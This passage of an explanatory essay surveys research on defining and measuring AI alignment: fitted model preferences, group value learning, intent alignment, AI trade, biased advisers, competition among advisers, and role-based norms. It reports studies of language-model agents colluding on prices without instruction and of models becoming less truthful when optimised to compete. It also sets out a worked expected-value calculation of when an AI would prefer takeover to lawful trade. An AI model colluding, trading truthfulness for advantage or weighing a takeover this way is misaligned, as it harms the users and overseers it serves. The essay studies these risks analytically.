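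Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model in other contexts. The models might also have doubted that the promise was real. A model trained to do its best whoever benefits would produce the same result, which most developers would welcome. In each case, the fitted utilities predict the model's effort poorly, though they may better predict behaviour that resembles the original choices. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance.

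### Learning the values of groups

Computing an alignment score also requires the preferences of the people an AI system serves, who rarely all want the same thing. Averaging their answers could produce a utility function that fits none of them, while fitting one to each person requires a lot of data. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead look for a small number of groups.

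They assume that people nearly agree about what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. A shared reward function scores behaviour on every value, and each group has weights that add up to 1. Suppose one way of handling a fire scores 6 for professionalism and 4 for closeness to the people in danger, and another scores 4 and 5. A group with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers the first, by 5.6 to 4.2, while a group with those weights reversed prefers the second, by 4.8 to 4.4.

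The input consists of comparisons between pairs of trajectories. For each pair, an agent reports which trajectory it prefers overall and which better serves each separate value, with ties allowed. One comparison reveals little about the weights. In the example, anyone who gives professionalism more than a third of the weight prefers the first trajectory, so weights of 0.4 and 0.9 lead to the same answer. The algorithm therefore combines many comparisons:

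1. Assign each agent to the group whose weights best reproduce its overall preferences.
2. Adjust the shared scores to fit the agents' judgments about single values, and each group's weights to fit its members' overall preferences.
3. Train a policy that can serve any of the groups, and ask a random selection of agents to compare trajectories from what it has tried.
4. Repeat with the new answers, dropping groups that have no members.

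More groups can describe individuals better but are harder to tell apart. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define representativeness as the share of an agent's comparisons that its group's weights reproduce, averaged over agents. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. The algorithm looks for groups that minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

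They tested it on simulated agents in two simple environments, one with firefighters and the other with a self-driving car that weighs reaching its destination, safety and comfort. The alternative in the table is an existing algorithm that learns from preferences but doesn't look for groups, so they added a grouping step to it.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | 15 | 28 |
| **Different sets of weights among them** | 5 | 14 |
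| **Groups found** | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| **Representativeness** | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| **Representativeness of the alternative** | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| **Conciseness** | 4.9% | 4.4% |

In the car environment, the groups' weights mispredicted 9.2% of an average agent's comparisons, while the two most similar groups disagreed on only 4.4%. Whether an agent belongs to one of these two groups or the other may therefore mean little. Two groups with different weights also sometimes ended up with the same policy, so the system behaved the same way for both.

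The simulated agents were built to fit the method's assumptions. They shared one meaning for each value and combined the values by simple weighting. Real people may disagree about what counts as safe, or refuse to give up any safety for any amount of comfort. They would also have to answer separate questions about every value, which gives the question format more chances to affect the result.

### Which comparisons the estimates can bear

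The evidence supports ranking a model's preferences among a few clearly different outcomes. A researcher can have reasonable confidence in a comparison if the model gives the same answer whichever option comes first and across several wordings, and still gives it when a neutral answer is available. Kendall's τ over such comparisons is meaningful, as long as the researcher reports how many pairs the model declined to rank. Fine distinctions, such as a model's ranking of 11 countries, don't meet this standard.

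The evidence for how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another is much weaker. The spacing of the fitted utilities comes from how consistently the model repeats its answers, which needn't match what it would risk or give up for an outcome. If it always picks w over x and x over y, gaps of 4 and 4 predict its answers almost exactly as well as gaps of 4 and 40. The gambles in *Utility Engineering* test spacing better, but they were only described to the models, and an average improvement in agreement with expected utility doesn't establish the spacing for any one pair. Correlation and the distances built on it depend on that spacing, so a precise alignment score from these utilities would be misleading, and exchange rates between lives are even less reliable.

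Measurement error also limits how high any score can be expected to go. If two sets of questions about the same agent produce utilities that correlate at only 0.8, and the errors are independent, two agents with identical preferences would also be expected to score about 0.8. H and Near have the same correlation, even though they disagree. A researcher who wants to know whether a model differs from a person should therefore first measure how much each one's utilities vary when the questions change.

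## Shared values or workable arrangements

People hire lawyers and accountants without checking whether their preferences match. They rely on contracts, competition and professional rules to get the service they want. If similar arrangements work for AI systems, a system could serve people well even when its preferences differ from theirs.

### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system, A, aligned with its operator, H, when A tries to do what H wants. This definition, often called intent alignment, doesn't compare A's preferences with H's. It concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose A thinks H likes apples and sets off to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it is trying to get H what H wants.

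The definition distinguishes between two assistants that cause H the same regret. Near chooses x over w because it likes x better. Another assistant might choose x because it wrongly believes x is H's favourite. H loses 1 in both cases, but only Near is misaligned in Christiano's sense. H can correct the other assistant by telling it the truth, whereas Near may already know what H prefers.

Christiano called his definition imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for a machine to try, and its training objective is a poor guide. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. The definition also leaves out some serious failures, which Christiano regards as a separate problem. A system that sincerely tried to help might still corrupt H's values, for example by inventing irresistible entertainment or persuasive bad arguments.

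"What H wants" is ambiguous too. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes alignment with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. King Midas's wish shows the danger of following instructions literally, since everything he touched turned to gold, including things he needed. These targets can also conflict. A smoker may tell an assistant to order cigarettes and mean it, and his past choices may show the same preference. But if he were better informed and thinking clearly, he might prefer that the assistant refuse.

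Researchers often don't specify which target they mean. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and analysed 85 of them in full. They found broad agreement on the general idea but called the definitions "diverse and often shallow". Some papers define alignment as coordinating objective functions, which the reviewers trace to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Some set a broad goal without explaining how to reach it. Others, including Sierra and colleagues, define the alignment of norms with values, and some give no definition. The reviewers kept only papers that tried to define alignment and discussed the difficulties of achieving it, so missing definitions may be more common in the wider literature.

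These differences affect whether a particular assistant counts as aligned. When w is available, Top-only is exactly aligned if we measure H's regret. It is misaligned if we compare full rankings, and also by Christiano's definition if it chooses w only because it likes w. McKinlay and colleagues propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process in which people and machines express values and put them into practice, despite limited understanding and conflicting demands from different groups. Their definition describes the work of aligning a system but provides no test of whether Top-only is aligned.

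### Serving someone for a wage

A might try to do what H wants because it shares H's values, or because H offers it something in return. In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Christiano's definition blurs this distinction. His example is an AI system that wants only paperclips. A human pays it for useful work, and it spends the money on paperclips. Both are better off, just as an agent that cares only about heat and one that cares only about light can both gain by swapping candles for logs.

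Barnett suspects that people disagree about how hard alignment is partly because some have shared values in mind and others have trade. Sharing values may require an almost perfect match, since strong optimisation can turn a small difference into a large loss, whereas trade requires only that both sides gain by keeping their agreements. He imagines AI systems that own property, sell their labour and obey the law, while people live partly on their capital and on government benefits. Taking over the world would be risky for such systems, and war usually wastes resources that trade would preserve.

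The main objection is that a bargain lasts only while both sides need it. A system powerful enough to take whatever it wanted would have no reason to keep trading, just as people don't bargain with farm animals. Barnett answers that human societies already depend on cooperation between people with different values. A restaurant's cook and customers trade for mutual benefit, and younger people don't generally seize the property of the old, though they could. He attributes the treatment of animals partly to their inability to make contracts or take part in a legal system. He also expects AI systems to want laws that protect the weak, because newer systems will eventually make each of them obsolete.

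Suppose lawful trade is worth 10 to A, a successful takeover 100, and a failed one −20. A then prefers trade if a takeover has less than a 25% chance of success. If A's lawful income rises to 70, the threshold rises to 75%. Barnett expects highly skilled systems to earn more, which would make trade more attractive. His critics expect greater skill to also improve the odds of a takeover. If A shared H's preferences, it would count H's losses as its own, so better odds would not tempt it to harm H.

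The human comparison also depends on more than trade. Old people have relatives who care about them and neighbours who think robbery is wrong, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. Barnett accepts that AI systems might need to absorb some human culture and be inclined to compromise, so the arrangement he describes requires some shared norms, though not identical goals. A more ordinary weakness is that H can pay only for results that H can observe, so the terms of the contract become a proxy for what H wants.

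### Advice from a biased expert

Different preferences can make an arrangement less useful even if both sides keep to it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this for advice in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model to test language models.

Suppose the best share of a user's savings to invest in the stock market is ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An adviser knows ω, but the user doesn't. The adviser sends a message that costs nothing and that the user can't check, and the user then invests a share a. Their utilities are

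user: −(a − ω)²  adviser: −(a − ω − b)².

The adviser always wants the user to invest b more than is best for the user, and the user knows this.

If the user believed exact figures, the adviser would overstate ω by b, and if the user subtracted b to correct for this, the adviser would add more. Exact figures therefore can't be credible, but vaguer messages can. When b is 0.1, the adviser can say "low" if ω is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The user then invests 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If ω is 0.3, the adviser wants the user to invest 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. When ω is lower, the adviser prefers 0.15, and when it is higher, 0.65, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

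The same reasoning applies to more messages. For the adviser to be indifferent at every boundary, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the first has width ℓ, their widths add up to

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since ℓ must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table shows how this affects the user.

| Bias b | Correlation of utilities | Most messages possible | User's average squared error | Error if the adviser decides |
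|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.98 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| **0.1** | 0.92 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| **0.25** | 0.69 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.052 |

The correlation treats all combinations of ω and a as equally likely. When b is 0.25, the correlation is still 0.69, but the adviser can send only one credible message. That message is the same for every ω, so it conveys nothing, and the user does no better than by always investing half. An adviser can therefore be useless even when it is moderately aligned with the user, as measured by correlation.

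The last column shows that the user would do better by letting the adviser decide, because the adviser would use its information and overshoot by at most b. This works only because the disagreement is small and constant. In the earlier example with two goods, the agent cared about only one good and did unlimited damage when it controlled both.

The adviser also loses from the lack of trust. Its average loss equals the user's average squared error plus b², so it would gain if it could bind itself in advance to tell the truth. The difficulty is that it is free to choose its message after learning ω.

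Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the adviser's role, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts. They usually reported ω + b rather than a vague message, so anyone who knew b could recover ω. On a scale where 1 means that messages reveal everything, the models averaged 0.82 at the largest bias (excluding one that often ignored the required format), compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Prompting the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

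Some of the models were capable of strategic vagueness. When the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium contained, the models built for step-by-step reasoning stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and condition, compared with at most 0.5% for the other models. These results are reassuring about the models' default behavior, but the models' payoffs existed only in the prompt, and promised outcomes had little influence on models' effort in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments. A user who didn't know b would also be misled by it every time.

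### Competition between advisers

A user might do better by consulting several advisers with different biases. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study when competition between such advisers can replace a perfectly aligned one. One of their examples is a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's utility increases with good treatment and with sales of its sponsor's drugs. Because the companies compete for the same sales, these biases cancel if we average the systems' utilities.

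The general condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' utilities must come close to the user's. Let Uᵢ be adviser i's utility and u the user's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ that aren't negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. The user doesn't have to know the weights. No single adviser has to be close to her preferences, but if all of them want something that she doesn't, no weighting can remove it.

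In the game, each adviser first commits to a rule for how it will converse, as a developer does by releasing a fixed model. The user learns the rules, consults the advisers and chooses an action. Collina and colleagues prove that, in every Nash equilibrium between the advisers, her utility is at most 2ε below what one perfectly aligned adviser would give her. This guarantee holds if a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action given what she and the advisers know. It also holds without that assumption if she tests all the advisers and then relies only on the best one. A further version covers users who sometimes choose inferior actions, but it requires more assumptions about the information each side has.

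The example of a trial shows why the proof works. A judge initially believes there is a 2/3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and both lawyers know the truth.

| | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convict the guilty** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Convict the innocent** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Acquit the guilty** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Acquit the innocent** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's utility is the sum of the lawyers' utilities, so ε is 0. If the judge learns the truth, she gets 2, the prosecutor expects 4/3 and the defence lawyer expects 2/3.

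Suppose instead that each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without further evidence. The defence lawyer commits to calling all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she acquits if she breaks ties that way. Her expected utility is only 5/3. The prosecutor gets 2/3 and the defence lawyer gets 1.

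This isn't an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could raise his utility from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth. In general, if the user does worse than she would with the truth, the weighted sum of the advisers' utilities must also be lower, so at least one of them would gain by telling the truth, and one truthful adviser is enough to inform her. When the match is imperfect, the weighted sum can be wrong by ε in each of the two situations being compared, so the guarantee subtracts 2ε.

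An adviser that commits in advance will sometimes tell the truth even without competitors, as the investment adviser would have done. The defence lawyer wouldn't, so competition helps in cases like his. Collina and colleagues note that commitment may become a less realistic assumption as AI systems increasingly remember past interactions and change. Advice would then be closer to Crawford and Sobel's model.

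### Evidence for the condition

Differently biased advisers could arise because several developers try to match the user's preferences and each makes its own errors. If the errors are independent and average to zero, a large enough set of models will satisfy the condition with high probability. With ten actions and ten states, for example, 415 models are enough to make ε at most 0.1 with 95% probability, according to the formula in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. The user could then lose up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer models may be enough in practice, because the formula is conservative.

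Assuming that models' errors are independent is a strong assumption. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even across developers. If their errors are also similar, adding models won't remove those errors.

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of models match people's preferences better than individual models do. In one test, they wrote 100 variants of a prompt that asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, and treated the answers to the original prompt as the user's utilities. The best weighted combination's average squared error was about 52% lower than the best single variant's. In a second test, which used people's actual film ratings as the target, it was 71% lower. Simple averaging did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single variant. In a third test, weighted combinations of nine language models also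 matched people's survey answers better than the best single model.

These results support the general idea but don't establish that the theorem's condition holds. The theorem requires a close match for every action and state, and a low average error is compatible with a few large mistakes. In the ethics test, one model with different prompts played both the user and all the advisers.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers. The user's utility was never below the theoretical bound and was usually above it. In most cases, adding a second adviser raised her utility significantly. The games had only a few states, and the players could calculate their best strategies.

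The user in all these games can also judge how well each adviser serves her, but real audiences may choose the adviser they find most appealing. Competition helps the user only if advisers win by serving her interests. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied language models that compete for customers, voters and attention on social media. They found that optimising the models for success could make them less aligned, even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

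### Collusion

The guarantee also depends on each adviser acting alone, since a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one player can make by itself. In the trial, the two lawyers can't both gain by hiding the truth, because their utilities add up to the judge's and the truth gives her the most she can get. But one lawyer could pay the other. Suppose each unit of utility is worth £3,000 to the defence lawyer and £1,000 to the prosecutor. Misleading the judge, as in the example, is then worth £1,000 to the defence lawyer and costs the prosecutor about £667. If the defence lawyer paid the prosecutor £800 to stay silent, both lawyers would benefit, and the judge's utility would fall from 2 to 5/3.

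Advisers who meet repeatedly may not need payments. One that could gain today by telling the truth might stay quiet if it expected the others to retaliate later. Pricing experiments show that language models can sustain a similar pattern without being told to. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a simulated market in which two copies of a DeepSeek model set prices for 300 rounds. Prompted only to maximise profit, they charged more than the competitive price. Telling them to avoid collusion reduced their profits but left customers worse off too. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

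*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found high prices when similar agents competed, and differences between the agents generally weakened the effect. Differences in model size were an exception, since a larger model could set a high price for a smaller one to follow. Neither pricing experiment tested advice, but if advice works in the same way, a varied market would help the user by making collusion harder and by making it more likely that some weighted combination of advisers matches her preferences.

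### Norms suited to a role

Competition still takes the user's utility as the standard of success. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues challenge that standard in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They question four common assumptions:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- A system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
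- A system aligned with several people should satisfy their combined preferences.

One of their objections is that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. For example, someone may prefer a bad play to a good film because a friend is acting in it. A utility table would record the preference but not the reason, so we couldn't use it to predict what she would choose if her friend left the cast. People may also hold values they can't measure against each other, and their preferences change over time and between contexts. If someone wakes up wanting to save money but wants to spend it by night, it isn't clear which preference an aligned system should satisfy.

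An observer can't tell what people want from their behaviour alone either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out the theory that people act against their own preferences. Someone who always orders coffee probably likes it, but a person who hates coffee and always chooses what they don't want would behave the same way. The observer also needs assumptions about how people make decisions, and those can't come from the choices being observed.

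"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would follow the norms of a good assistant, and systems in other roles would follow other norms. Suppose a client asks an assistant to exaggerate his income on a loan application. A system aligned with his preferences would do it, while one that follows the norms of a good assistant would refuse to lie but still help him write a strong, honest application.

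A defender of preferences can reply that the lender has preferences too, and so do future borrowers, who would pay more if lenders stopped trusting applications. Counting everyone's preferences, as social alignment requires, might also lead the system to refuse. Role-based norms need a justification too, and an obvious one is that people prefer to live under them. If so, preferences still matter, but as one basis for choosing the rules rather than each action.

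The two approaches can still conflict. If this client would gain more from the lie than everyone else would lose, a system that maximises combined preferences would lie, while a norm against lying would forbid it. Gabriel makes a related point about rights, which limit what anyone may do to a person even when others would benefit. He suggests that such limits may be harder to build into systems trained to maximise a reward than theories that maximise some total.

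People can also agree on a norm for different reasons, without first combining their preferences into a single ranking. One person may want assistants to be honest as a matter of principle, while another may want it because honesty keeps loans cheap. Gabriel similarly argues that the central task is to find principles for AI that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the one true morality.

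A powerful group can dominate the negotiation of norms, and people who agree on a norm may interpret it differently when a new case arises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and say they don't offer a decisive argument for any of its claims. Norms also leave many choices open. If H asks an assistant to book a holiday and the norms of its role permit w, x, y and z, the assistant still needs to know which H would like best.
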